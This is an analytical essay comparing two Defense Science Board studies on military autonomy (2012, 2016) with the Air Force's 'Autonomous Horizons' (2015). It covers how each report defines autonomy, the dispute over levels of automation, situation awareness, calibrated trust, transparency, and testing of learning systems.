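# Defense Science Board studies of autonomy (2012, 2016) and the US Air Force's "Autonomous Horizons" (2015) compared

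## What are the three reports, and what was each asked to do?

Three reports published between 2012 and 2016 examined how the US military should use machines that act with some independence of a human operator. The Defense Science Board (DSB) wrote the 2012 and 2016 reports. Mica Endsley, then Chief Scientist of the Air Force, wrote "Autonomous Horizons", published in 2015. The machines ranged from aircraft that could land themselves to software that sifted surveillance data, although people still steered most of the military's unmanned vehicles by remote control. All three reports criticized designers for concentrating on the machine and giving too little thought to the person who had to work with it.

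Neither body sets policy. The DSB is a federal advisory committee that gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense, and its reports carry a notice that their conclusions need not match the official position of the Department of Defense (DoD). The Chief Scientist's office states in a similar notice that it advises the Air Force and does not make policy decisions.

The earliest of the three, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (July 2012) by the Defense Science Board (DSB), began with a memorandum of 29 March 2010. In it, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official responsible for buying weapons, asked the DSB to look for missed opportunities to use autonomy, "systemic barriers" to its use, and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the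 task force, which stopped gathering information in October 2011. The 2012 DSB report concluded that the department was making too little use of autonomy that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing, waypoint navigation and automatic return to base when communications fail. It blamed poor design, a lack of coordination between the services' research programs, and the wartime rush to field unmanned vehicles before anyone had settled how to use them or train for them. Many operators first learned to use these systems in combat and did not trust them to behave as intended.

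The Air Force report had a looser origin. In 2014 the service's leaders published a 30-year strategy that put weight on autonomy. Endsley's successor, Greg Zacharias (2015), in *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, a statement to a House of Representatives subcommittee, also traced the report to a 2014 wargame called Future Games. Endsley signed the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) on 1 June 2015, and the Air Force released it on 22 June, according to a service news item that MilitarySpot (2015) reposted. It was to be the first of three volumes. Volume I dealt with people and machines as a team, Volume II would take up machine intelligence, and Volume III would cover cyber security, communications and command and control. (The next volume to appear, The Way Forward, came only in 2019.)

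"Autonomous Horizons" looked at Air Force systems over the next several decades. Its main conclusion was that nearly all operations in that time would still need both people and software. The hoped-for gains in speed, range and manpower would therefore come only if engineers designed the two to work as one team, an approach called human-autonomy teaming. Shortly before publication, Endsley told reporters that there were "no plans" to take people out of decisions to release weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

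In November 2014, before Endsley published, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics asked the DSB for a new study to identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems hindering greater operational use of autonomy in every domain of warfare. Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, led a group of more than fifty members, including employees of Amazon, Google, IBM and Boeing. The group finished gathering information in August 2015, and the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (the 2016 DSB report) followed in June 2016. David and Nielsen judged that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, that commercial firms were advancing faster than the department, and that adversaries could get the same technology, so the department had to speed up. They made 26 recommendations,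 ranking department-wide changes to engineering, testing, training and governance above any single weapons programme, with trust as the common theme.

None of the three reports was asked whether the armed forces should want more autonomy. The 2010 memorandum called for "more aggressive application" of it, the 2014 charge took greater use as the goal, and Endsley worked from a strategy already committed to it. The reports' shared support for more autonomy is therefore weak evidence that more is better. Their views on what kind of autonomy to use, and under what conditions, are more informative because the reports were free to disagree on those questions.

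### Three meanings of autonomy

The reports disagreed about how to define autonomy. The 2012 task force, led by Murphy and Shields, thought the services had wasted time and money arguing over definitions, and it offered a deliberately broad one.

| Report | What autonomy is | Where automation ends and autonomy begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 DSB report | A capability that helps the larger human-machine system accomplish a mission; anything "delegated to the machine" counts | Nowhere in particular: an automatic action can qualify |
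| *Autonomous Horizons* | "Well-designed and highly capable automation", at one end of a spectrum of control | Gradually, as software copes with more conditions that its designers did not foresee |
| 2016 DSB report | The capability to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal | At a threshold: a system whose rules permit no deviation is only automated |

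Both DSB studies describe autonomy as the result of delegating a decision within set bounds. David and Nielsen's 2016 study adds a test of what the machine can do with that decision. Endsley's "Autonomous Horizons" keeps automation as a separate term for a machine that performs only the specific actions it was built for, but treats autonomy as a large extension of automation.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows how much the wording of the definitions matters. The system detects an impending crash into the ground, projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last instant and returns the aircraft to the pilot with its wings level. Under the 2012 definition it is autonomous, because the machine performs the recovery itself. *Autonomous Horizons* lists automatic recovery from terrain collisions as an example of automation and, eight pages later, gives the F-16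 system as an example of full autonomy. The two labels are compatible if automation and autonomy lie on a spectrum, but they are then of little use for classifying systems. Under the 2016 definition, the answer depends on whether picking an escape path counts as composing and selecting a course of action or only as following a fixed rule.

The same difficulty affects the headline findings. The 2012 report said that the department underused autonomy, and its prime examples were waypoint navigation and automatic landing. By the 2016 report's test, much of that would be automation, and the 2016 report said that most of the department's unmanned vehicles were remotely operated rather than autonomous. Its call for faster adoption of autonomy therefore referred to a different set of machines.

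The reports also focused on somewhat different systems. The 2012 task force took most of its examples from unmanned vehicles, but it objected to any sharp division between autonomy in vehicles and autonomy in software for planning or data analysis. The 2016 DSB report used the term "autonomy in motion" for robots and vehicles, and "autonomy at rest" for software such as planning tools and expert advisers.

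The 2012 report said that no fully autonomous systems exist, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. The 2016 report similarly said that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense. In "Autonomous Horizons", Endsley allowed for functions that run with no human intervention, but expected most applications over the following 30 years to be semi-autonomous.

### Situation awareness

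Endsley's argument depends on situation awareness, a concept from her own research. It consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next, which *Autonomous Horizons* numbers as levels 1, 2 and 3.

For example, a pilot glances at the fuel gauge. At level 1, the pilot sees that the tanks hold less than the flight plan predicted. At level 2, the pilot understands that a headwind is using up the reserve and that the planned destination is now barely within reach. At level 3, the pilot projects that the nearest alternative airfield will also be out of reach in fifteen minutes, so any diversion has to start now. An accurate gauge supplies only the first level, so a tired or distracted pilot can read it correctly and still fail to divert in time.

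That is why Endsley wanted software to communicate its understanding and projections as well as raw status, and wanted communication to go both ways. Teammates need shared situation awareness, which means having the same picture of whatever both their tasks depend on. If software manages the fuel while the pilot chooses the route, both need the same estimate of remaining range, but the pilot doesn't need to know which pump is running.

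The idea has a long history in Endsley's work, and *Autonomous Horizons* in part applies that work to the Air Force. Endsley wrote or co-wrote nine of its 54 references. This makes the report more unified than committee reports usually are, but it also means that the report's agreement with Endsley's earlier findings is not independent confirmation of them.

### Shared people and shared wording

Zacharias is the only person with a documented role in all three projects. He briefed the 2012 task force on behalf of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. He then succeeded Endsley and took over the plan for the remaining volumes of *Autonomous Horizons*, and later sat on the 2016 study as a member from the Air Force. Endsley does not appear in any of the DSB's lists of members and briefers.

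The Chief Scientist's office had ties to the DSB before Endsley's time. The 2012 DSB report quotes at length from *Technology Horizons*, which the office published in 2010, and a J.A. Dahm of the Air Force briefed the task force on the strategic future of autonomy. The briefer was very probably the author of *Technology Horizons*, because FlightGlobal used the phrase "Dahm's report" for a document that urged the Air Force to cut manpower costs through automation, a theme of that report.

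The 2016 DSB study was bigger than the 2012 one and had new leaders, but the two shared many people, so the second was not a fresh look at the subject. Murphy and Shields, the 2012 co-chairs, both returned as members in 2016, along with Brent Appleby, Adele Howe, James McCarthy and Anita Jones. Gill Pratt of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, briefed both groups.

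Endsley credited the 2012 DSB report as the source of two things in *Autonomous Horizons*: the definition of automation and the first figure, which maps areas of an aircraft where autonomy could be used. The two reports share at least five references, including a 1997 article by David Kaber and Endsley on how people lose track of automated systems. They draw on much of the same research but take opposite views on whether "levels of autonomy" help a designer. The 2016 DSB report cites two articles by Endsley, neither of them *Autonomous Horizons*, in a footnote to a passage on keeping a record of a machine's reasoning.

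Endsley credited the idea that an autonomous system has "a degree of self-government" to a different document, the 2013 autonomy strategy of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). *Human-Machine Teaming*, an AFRL briefing from February 2015 (Overholt, 2015), defines automation and autonomy on one slide, in almost exactly the same words as *Autonomous Horizons*. Its definition of automation is the one Endsley credited to the DSB. Whatever its first source, that definition was in circulation at the laboratory before Endsley's report came out.

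The laboratory's aims were close to Endsley's too. *Autonomy Science & Technology Strategy* (Overholt and Kearns, 2014) presented a vision of intelligent machines "seamlessly integrated with humans" and divided human-machine teaming into three tasks: calibrating trust, building a common understanding between people and machines, and allowing flexible decisions. The counterparts in *Autonomous Horizons* are informed trust, shared situation awareness and flexible autonomy. Endsley may have borrowed these ideas from the laboratory, but she had been publishing on situation awareness since the 1980s, so the influence could as easily have run the other way.

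Zacharias discussed all three studies in his statement to the House subcommittee on 19 November 2015. He went through the six main recommendations of the 2012 DSB report and argued that Air Force researchers had responded to them. He said that the laboratory embraced the task force's framework for dividing work between people and computers, "if not explicitly acknowledging its specific structure and nomenclature". The framework holds that this division should change during a mission, and he gave the flexible autonomy of *Autonomous Horizons* as an example. He declined to comment on open software and on tracking adversaries' systems because other offices handled them. Zacharias was defending the Air Force's record before the legislators who oversee it, and his claim about the framework is hard to assess. If researchers follow it without using its terms, their work looks much like ordinary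 good engineering, which is roughly how Zacharias himself described one part of the framework.

Zacharias also drew on the DSB's 2016 report seven months before it was published. His statement credits a "2015 DSB Autonomy Study" with recommending that autonomous systems be tested continuously throughout their life, a recommendation that appears in the 2016 report. He also used the terms "at rest" and "in motion", which the 2016 report defines in its introduction.

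Chapter 2 of the 2016 DSB report, on trust, also resembles the testimony in vocabulary and argument, though these similarities don't include copied sentences. Both texts refer to human or machine "teammates", to checks at design time and at run time, and to operators "in the loop", who approve a machine's actions, or "on the loop", who watch and can step in. Both also argue that a machine that learns will change its behaviour, so passing a test before delivery doesn't guarantee how it will behave later. Zacharias served on the study and could have carried phrases from either text to the other. Jon Bornstein, whom Zacharias cited as head of the department's working group on autonomy, was an executive secretary of the study, and James Overholt of AFRL was one of its government advisers.

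The chapter's more distinctive terms come from another source, a 2014 article by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues. A footnote credits the article for the requirements that teammates be able to observe, predict and direct a machine. Bradshaw was also a member of the study, but the report does not name the drafters of individual chapters.

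## How should work be divided between people and machines?

The three reports disagree most sharply over "levels of autonomy", scales that run from full manual control to full machine control. The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force told the Department of Defense to abandon these scales, but Endsley built the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's 2015 report, *Autonomous Horizons*, around them.

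### The case against levels

Most scales in military use derive from work the engineer Thomas Sheridan did for NASA. Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe an early ten-level version in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Sheridan and a colleague produced it by assigning five acts (getting, selecting, starting, approving and telling) to a person or a computer.

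The 2012 task force accepted Sheridan's scale as a way to describe what a person and a computer are doing at a given moment. It objected that the military services had turned the scale into a development roadmap, as though a vehicle should advance from one level to the next and then fly its whole mission at that level.

A mission doesn't have a single level of autonomy. An unmanned aircraft may hold its course without help while a person decides where to point the camera and checks a route drawn up by planning software, and this split may change with the weather. The task force also blamed the roadmaps for bad engineering. Teams that aimed for the next level added functions to the machine and neglected the displays that let operators confirm it was following the mission's priorities. The resulting brittle designs worked in foreseen conditions but failed outside them, and the services had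 to use more people to compensate. The task force suspected that talk of levels also increased commanders' fears of machines acting without limits.

### The 2012 framework and the Predator

The task force wanted designers to examine a system from three views instead of using levels of autonomy. In the echelon view, designers ask who makes each decision: the operator of a vehicle and its sensors, the leader of a section or team, or the mission commander. In 2012, most autonomy served the vehicle operator. Commanders still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software was well suited to the job.

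In the timeline view, designers ask how roles change during a mission. Software might plan the route before take-off, watch for events that make the plan obsolete, and land the aircraft. The remaining view covers five trade-offs that every design makes, intentionally or not.

| Trade-off | What designers balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best result in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | Brittleness |
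| Plans | Efficiency against a thorough check that the plan still fits | The system keeps to a wrong plan |
| Impact | Centralized against distributed control | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Perspectives | Local detail against the wider picture | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

(In one passage the task force swapped its definitions of "impact" and "perspectives", which is not a good omen for a tool meant for busy program managers.)

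The examples came mostly from the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, and others like it. Under "fitness", the task force noted that planners had expected to run 20 "orbits", or continuous patrols, for reconnaissance and finding targets. Demand grew to 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for one patrol to need 170 people. At that rate, 85 patrols would need 14,450. Under "perspectives", the task force reported that the Predator collected so much data that the number of analysts had to grow by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Under "responsibility", it estimated that 30% of operating costs were ones that automatic take-off and landing could reduce.

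These figures are convincing evidence that an "unmanned" aircraft can require a great many people, but weaker evidence for the framework. The number of orbits grew because commanders wanted more surveillance, and they would have wanted it even with a better division of labor. The take-off and landing figure points to a missed opportunity, but the task force could have found it without a theory of trade-offs. The framework is best read as a checklist of what designers should examine. It doesn't specify how much precision to give up for how much resilience, and the task force said that designers needed a formal measure of brittleness.

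### Flexible autonomy

Endsley's alternative in *Autonomous Horizons* was flexible autonomy, in which control of a function passes between person and machine as conditions change. She divided the work in any function into four components: monitoring the situation and combining data about it, generating options, choosing among them, and carrying out the choice. Giving more of these to the machine produces six common levels:

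- **Fully manual:** the person does everything.
- **Implementation aiding:** the person makes every decision and the machine carries it out, as when a smart weapon flies to a target that a person chose.
- **Situation awareness support:** the machine combines scattered data into a picture that suits the decision at hand.
- **Decision aiding:** the machine lists options and rates or ranks them.
- **Supervisory control:** the machine runs the whole function, while the person sets goals and can step in.
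- **Full autonomy:** the machine runs the function with no human guidance and no possibility of intervention.

Endsley wanted the airman to decide, in most cases, how much control to give the machine. She named five conditions that make it reasonable to give it more: the airman trusts the system in the present situation; the airman can verify its performance as it works; the risk is low or containable; the task needs something the machine does better, such as reacting very quickly or going where people would come under fire; and the machine is easy to interact with and predict. She allowed the machine to take control on its own only when the airman is unconscious or out of contact, when there is no time for a human decision, or when disaster is imminent.

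The task force and Endsley disagree less than it appears. The task force objected to setting one level for a whole vehicle and a whole mission, whereas Endsley set a level for one function and expected it to change. The task force also remarked that a system can be at several levels at once, which makes sense only if individual functions have levels. Its timeline view calls for roles to shift, as Endsley wanted.

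The remaining dispute is whether the levels form a scale, and the critics have a point. In the ten-level version that Kaber and Endsley tested, the computer alone generates options at level 7 and the person selects one. At level 8 the person and the computer generate options together, and the computer selects. Moving up from level 7 to level 8 therefore gives the person back a share in generating options. The levels are ten combinations of roles, and numbering them makes them look more orderly than they are.

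Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods made a broader critique in a 2013 article, "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'". The myths they rejected include the beliefs that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels of autonomy provide a scientific basis for roadmaps. The article gives the task force only limited independent support, because Woods had already written with Murphy, the task force's co-chair, and the 2012 DSB report cites several of Woods's works. The Defense Science Board (2016) cited the article when it said it would sometimes speak of autonomous "capabilities" instead of autonomous "systems".

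Endsley continued to defend levels of automation. Her slides for a 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, plot levels against separate functions such as guidance and targeting, with a note that the level for a task can change as needed. Her company, SA Technologies, lists among its publications a 2018 article called "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design". She is right on this narrow point, because someone has to decide how much of each function to give the machine, and experimenters need names for the alternatives they compare. But *Autonomous Horizons* also forecasts an "evolution towards increasing levels of autonomy", and a program manager could easily read that as the roadmap that the task force wanted to abolish.

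### The F-16 example

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a useful test case for comparing the three approaches. None of the reports works through this comparison, so what follows is an interpretation.

In the task force's framework, the system belongs to the lowest echelon, the aircraft and its pilot, and acts for a few seconds of the mission. The important trade-offs are fitness and responsibility. The recovery is very good at avoiding the ground, but a sudden climb could expose an aircraft that was flying low to hide from radar. A designer would have to decide before take-off how to weigh the pilot's immediate survival against the aim of the mission.

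For Endsley, one function is fully autonomous even though the pilot may be flying the rest of the aircraft by hand. This illustrates why levels of autonomy should apply to individual functions. It also raises a problem with her definition of full autonomy, which leaves no ability to intervene. She also wanted a manual override whenever a machine takes control by itself, but under a strict reading of her definition, a system with an override is under supervisory control, not fully autonomous.

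The 2016 study group would probably have worried about sabotage. Its discussion of cyber security considered machines that "wrest control from the human" to protect health and safety, and warned that new capabilities almost always bring new vulnerabilities. If an enemy could corrupt the aircraft's estimate of its own position, the system might pull up to avoid a mountain that wasn't there. The group proposed that systems check, while running, whether they are still within the conditions they were designed for.

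All three approaches can justify having the machine recover the aircraft when the pilot fails to. The case is easy because the machine monitors the pilot, and the pilot doesn't have to supervise the recovery. Most automation relies on people to monitor the machine, which they do poorly.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who supervises automation is slow to notice that it has failed, work out what is wrong and take over. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. One engine was gradually losing power, and the autopilot compensated so well that the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet. The crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the water.

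*Autonomous Horizons* attributes the problem to three causes. Displays often give little feedback about what the system is doing. People's attention declines as they monitor a system, sometimes after only 30 minutes. They also take in less when they watch a process than when they control it.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the last of these in a 1995 experiment in which an expert system helped people with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. This is the main experimental support for Endsley's advice to keep people active.

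Kaber and Endsley then compared all ten of their levels. Thirty university students had to eliminate colored boxes moving towards the center of a screen, earning rewards for each box eliminated and penalties for each one that got through. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, control switched to fully manual three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening, what it meant and what would come next.

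Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the decisions and the computer either helped carry them out or carried them out alone. They did worse when they and the computer generated strategies together. Sharing the choice of strategy with the computer made no significant difference. Students let the most boxes through under fully manual control.

Endsley and Kaber also studied 30 subjects in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Automating the execution of the task helped most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse when the automation failed. Situation awareness was higher when the computer chose between options. These results fit poorly with Endsley's later advice, which favors automating execution and treats automated decisions with caution.

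Flexible autonomy also raises the question of whether passing control back and forth keeps people alert. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied levels of automation and adaptive automation together. An earlier thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty people controlled a simulation while also watching a gauge. The experiment covered five levels of automation, each switched on for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100% of the time.

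The level of automation explained much of the difference in situation awareness and in performance on the main task. The share of time under automation had little effect on either, but it was the main influence on workload and on how well people watched the gauge. The two factors also interacted. "Batch Processing", in which the person decides and the computer carries out the decisions, gave the best overall performance of the five levels. Running the automation all the time was the best schedule overall, but Batch Processing was not the best level under that schedule. Shifting control, as flexible autonomy does, may be a good way to manage workload, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that it will restore a supervisor's situation awareness.

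This evidence is fairly thin support for advice about aircraft and weapons. The subjects in the ten-level experiment were students playing a game, and its trials lasted ten minutes, too short to show the decline in attention that Endsley placed at about half an hour. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the belief that a medium degree of automation is the best compromise as an assumption that few studies had tested systematically, "with somewhat mixed results". The evidence that people have trouble monitoring automation is stronger than the evidence that intermediate levels solve the problem. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review led from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) write that decades of research show automation adding considerable complexity for the people who monitor it. The 2016 study group likewise said it was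 well documented that people cannot "suddenly change mental gears" and diagnose a problem.

### Aids that criticize a human plan

Some decision aids avoid part of the problem by having the person contribute before the machine. An ordinary aid recommends a course of action before the person has chosen one. In *Autonomous Horizons*, Endsley reported that people combine such advice with their own judgment, which takes time, and that bad advice makes them more likely to err. She preferred aids that critique a plan the person has already made. The computer quickly simulates the plan under many conditions and points out where it might fail. Because the person plans first, the computer's advice cannot bias the initial choice.

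The reasoning is sound, and the approach uses the computer for something it does well. But the evidence is slight. She cited one 1994 experiment on en-route flight planning, by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy, and gave no figures from it. Critiquing also takes time, because the person has to finish a plan before the computer can critique it. It would suit a staff planning the next day's air operations much better than a crew facing an incoming missile.

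### How fast to automate

Endsley's first design guideline in *Autonomous Horizons* was to automate "only where necessary and at the lowest level necessary". She advised engineers to improve the displays and controls first, and to add autonomy only if workload was still too high. She argued that high levels of automation are expensive to develop and add complexity that can cancel the savings. The 2016 study group declared a "tipping point" and wrote that "speed matters", meaning both faster adoption of autonomy and faster decisions, which would let US forces act before an opponent could respond.

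These positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2016 study mostly discusses how quickly the department should adopt autonomy, while Endsley mostly discusses how much of it a given function needs. The department could follow both by rapidly fielding software that gathers information and carries out human decisions. Endsley accepted that defense against cyber attacks needs far more autonomy, because it has to work in milliseconds, without waiting for a person.

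The reports conflict over decisions that take people hours or days. The 2016 group observed that planning air operations often takes several days, and it wanted software that would suggest significant changes to the plan far more quickly. This would automate options and decisions, which Endsley said to regard "cautiously". To stay in the loop, the staff would have to examine each suggestion properly, which would take up much of the time saved.

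The 2015 and 2016 reports also differed on the value of flexibility. "Autonomous Horizons" called for flexible autonomy, in which functions can move between manual and fully autonomous control. The 2016 Defense Science Board study recommended deciding early how to divide the system into modules, so that the human role could evolve as the technology improved. It warned that building a system capable of both full human control and complete autonomy would be extreme and costly. Applying flexible autonomy to every function would come close to that, which is a good reason to reserve it for functions where conditions vary.

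Endsley's caution assumes that people will have to step in for the foreseeable future. Jonathan How, a control engineer at MIT, questioned this in a 2016 editorial, doubting Endsley's claim that complex systems cannot be made reliable. Endsley had given three reasons for that claim: complex hardware has more ways to fail, complex software has more bugs, and adversaries create situations that designers never considered. Better engineering could weaken the first two reasons but would do less about the third, because a capable enemy will look for whatever the engineers missed.

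In her 2018 slides she gave a stronger answer, which she called the automation conundrum. The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over. A more reliable system therefore fails less often but leaves people less prepared for each failure. She presented this alongside data on self-driving cars. Waymo's cars covered 1,244 miles per "disengagement", when the automated driving ended and a person took over, in 2015, and 5,596 miles in 2017. Human drivers covered 491,641 miles per crash. A disengagement is much milder than a crash, so the figures are not directly comparable, and they are now nine years old. The rapid improvement supports How's optimism about engineering. But people still need to be prepared to take over until the machine is reliable enough to work without them, as the F-16's recovery system is within its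 one narrow task.

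## What makes trust in an autonomous system well founded?

Anyone who supervises a machine has to judge when to rely on it and when to step in. People who trust it too much stop checking it, while those who trust it too little leave a working system unused. Calibrated trust avoids both errors because it matches how well the system performs the current task in current conditions. All three reports call for calibrated trust, but they differ on whose trust matters and what prevents trust from being calibrated.

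### Three accounts of trust

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force treated distrust mainly as an obstacle to adoption. It found that operators had doubts about autonomous systems and that commanders could not foresee how added autonomy would change a mission. It also called trust a major factor in the adoption of "taskable agents", machines that take over a whole mission while the person does other work.

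The doubters had a case, because the task force itself reported that the autonomous systems then in use had been fielded without formal testing in the wartime rush. This is hard to reconcile with its call for training that would "explicitly build trust" and its hope that trust would let the services send fewer people. Training that raises trust in a machine nobody has properly tested makes that trust less well calibrated. The task force had better reason to ask for ways to measure trust and to make the basis of a machine's decisions more apparent. It also suggested that crews start training early with a stand-in machine run by a person, so that they could work out how they wanted the real one to behave.

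Trust is still commonly treated as something the armed forces need more of. According to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), militaries regard trust as central to the success of robotics and artificial intelligence because personnel must trust the technology before they will use it, and the public and allies need confidence in it too.

In the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Endsley narrowed the question to one airman, one task and one situation. She wanted "informed trust", an accurate judgment of when to use autonomy, how much of it to use and when to intervene. She sorted the influences on that judgment into three groups:

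- **System factors** include the machine's reliability, how reliable it seems, how understandable and predictable it is, and how recently it failed. People lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly.
- **Individual factors** include the airman's confidence in doing the task unaided and general willingness to trust.
- **Situational factors** include time pressure, workload, the effort required and competing tasks.

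This list mixes reasons to trust a machine, such as reliability, with things that merely cause people to trust it. Time pressure, for example, may lead a busy pilot to accept the software's answer, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. Designers still need to know about both, because they can respond to time pressure by making the software quicker to check.

Much of Endsley's design advice serves that purpose. She wanted software with few operating modes, a clear display of the current mode and consistent behavior. She warned against lifelike faces and glib conversation, which lead people to overestimate a machine and then lose trust in it. The machine should also monitor its own health, including whether its data are out of date and whether its design assumptions still hold. Airmen should train with it both inside and outside the conditions it was built for, so that they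 learn to recognize when it is approaching its limits.

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study extended the question of trust to the whole life of a system and to people who never operate it. Designers, testers, commanders, lawmakers and the public all have to decide whether to trust it. A good cockpit display does little to help a lawmaker, who needs test results before the system is used and an explanation if something goes wrong.

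The Defense Science Board's 2016 study separated trustworthiness at design time from trustworthiness at run time. Suppose engineers show that a drone navigates accurately with good satellite signals. If an enemy then transmits false signals, the finding is still true but no longer applies, and someone or something has to notice that during the mission. The study also listed six barriers to trust and proposed remedies for them in various parts of the report.

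| Barrier | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The machine senses and reasons unlike a person | It uses data that its human teammates don't have | Recommendations that the machine can explain and justify |
| It has little awareness of itself or its surroundings | It misses ice on a wing or false satellite signals | Monitoring of its own health and design limits |
| It is hard to observe, predict, direct or audit | Teammates can't tell what it will do next or stop it in time | Advance indications, ways to intervene and a lasting record |
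| People and machine don't understand each other's goals | A crew and a computer pursue different goals during a landing | Training, and software that recognizes the operator's aim |
| The interface is ineffective | Pointing and clicking is too slow in an emergency | Natural language and better visual displays |
| The machine learns | Its behavior outgrows the original tests | Testing throughout its life |

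### What the machine should show

Endsley's version of transparency covers the machine's goals, assumptions, present and intended actions, and how much confidence its data and algorithms deserve. She combined this with shared situation awareness at three levels. For perception, the airman and the machine should each have information on who is doing which task and whether the data are valid. For comprehension, each should have information on how the other's work affects its own, and for projection, on the other's planned next actions. Two people looking at the same display can interpret it differently, and Endsley expected a wider gap between a person and software, which may have different sensors and a different model of the world.

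She wanted communication to work in both directions, with the machine estimating what a piece of information would mean to the airman and perhaps judging whether the airman was overloaded or unconscious.

The 2016 group asked for four properties. Observability means teammates can see the machine's relevant state, and predictability means they can anticipate its actions. These two largely overlap with Endsley's levels. Directability means a teammate can correct or stop the machine in time, which requires a working control as well as a display. Auditability means the machine keeps an unalterable, comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions. Endsley also wanted software to explain its reasoning, but mainly to help the airman decide how far to trust it. The 2016 group wanted a record that would remain available after the event, which suits its wider audience of testers and lawmakers.

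The Defense Science Board's 2012 report already used some of this vocabulary. Its technology chapter called for "mutual predictability", "directability" and common ground between people and robots, citing a 2004 article by Gary Klein and colleagues. The task force also admitted that it was still an open question how to show what a robot was doing and why.

Endsley and the 2016 group both illustrated mismatched goals with an aircraft landing. Endsley imagined a pilot trying to go around (abandon the approach and climb away) while the automation tried to land. The 2016 group described the reverse, in which the crew wanted to continue the approach while the flight computer tried to go around. The group gave this as a historical example of the conflicts behind many automation-related airline accidents in the 1990s.

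The crash of China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994 fits the 2016 version, although neither report names it. The first officer accidentally put the Airbus A300 into go-around mode, and the crew kept trying to land. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. The captain had noticed the wrong mode, so a clearer display of what the autopilot was set to do might not have been enough. The crew also needed a simple way to overrule the autopilot, but pushing on the control column did not disconnect it in that mode. The accident strongly supports listing directability separately from transparency.

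### Testing machines that learn

In 2012 the task force saw machine learning mostly as a missed opportunity. The leading entries in two contests for driverless vehicles, DARPA's Grand Challenge and Urban Challenge, had relied on it heavily, while commercial unmanned vehicles could barely learn. The task force's list of research gaps in learning included the cost of labeling training data and false alarms in detecting unusual events, but not the difficulty of understanding what a system has learned.

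The task force recognized that autonomy would disrupt testing. Testers were used to repeating a scripted test and comparing the result with a specification, but an autonomous system may reach its goal by a route that nobody scripted. Test ranges often ended a test when the vehicle left its planned path, and in many cases safety devices destroyed or damaged the vehicle. The task force wanted models that could predict a system's decisions and give the uncertainty of each prediction. It cited as an example Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which gave its best answer along with the basis for it and a level of confidence.

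Endsley was warier of learning systems, though she accepted that they could handle more conditions than any designer could list in advance. A system built on simple rules can provide an explanation of its decisions, whereas a deep neural network may be fast and adaptive but provide little explanation. Even the developers often don't fully understand how a learning system will behave. Engineers can extract approximate rules from it, but those rules may leave out some of its behavior.

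She also described a dilemma about software that learns. If aircraft of the same type keep learning in service, each may learn different lessons, and an airman who knows one can't assume that the next will act the same way. But if engineers freeze the software after training, it may be as brittle as older automation. *Autonomous Horizons* calls for new validation methods but doesn't resolve the dilemma.

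The 2016 study came closer to describing a procedure. Testers would simulate thousands of random but realistic scenarios and measure how often the system met the required standard. They would then try extreme cases in the real world to check that the system behaved as the simulation predicted. Israel Aerospace Industries had already used a program called Gazebo to run large numbers of simulations this way. Testing would continue after delivery, and users could go back to an earlier version if an update behaved unacceptably. This would require the department to loosen its strict separation between testing during development and testing for operational use.

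The group proposed starting with logistics software because experts can readily judge whether a supply plan is good. That would be a sensible trial of frequent updates and continuous testing, but it would reveal less about how to judge a weapon's decisions, which may have no quick or agreed measure of quality. The group conceded that learning software has no "single, known correct answer".

Simulation is also only as good as its model of the system, and the group found that some defense programs let their models go out of date as the design changed. Random scenarios are also a poor test against an enemy who searches for the one situation that defeats the machine. The group therefore wanted red teaming, in which an independent team attacks the system as an adversary would, at every stage from the first concept to training in the field. Red teams would try jamming, false sensor signals and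 cyber attacks. An enemy might also stage misleading events to "mis-train" a machine that learns. Red teaming can't prove that no weaknesses remain, and the group expected some to go unnoticed until after deployment.

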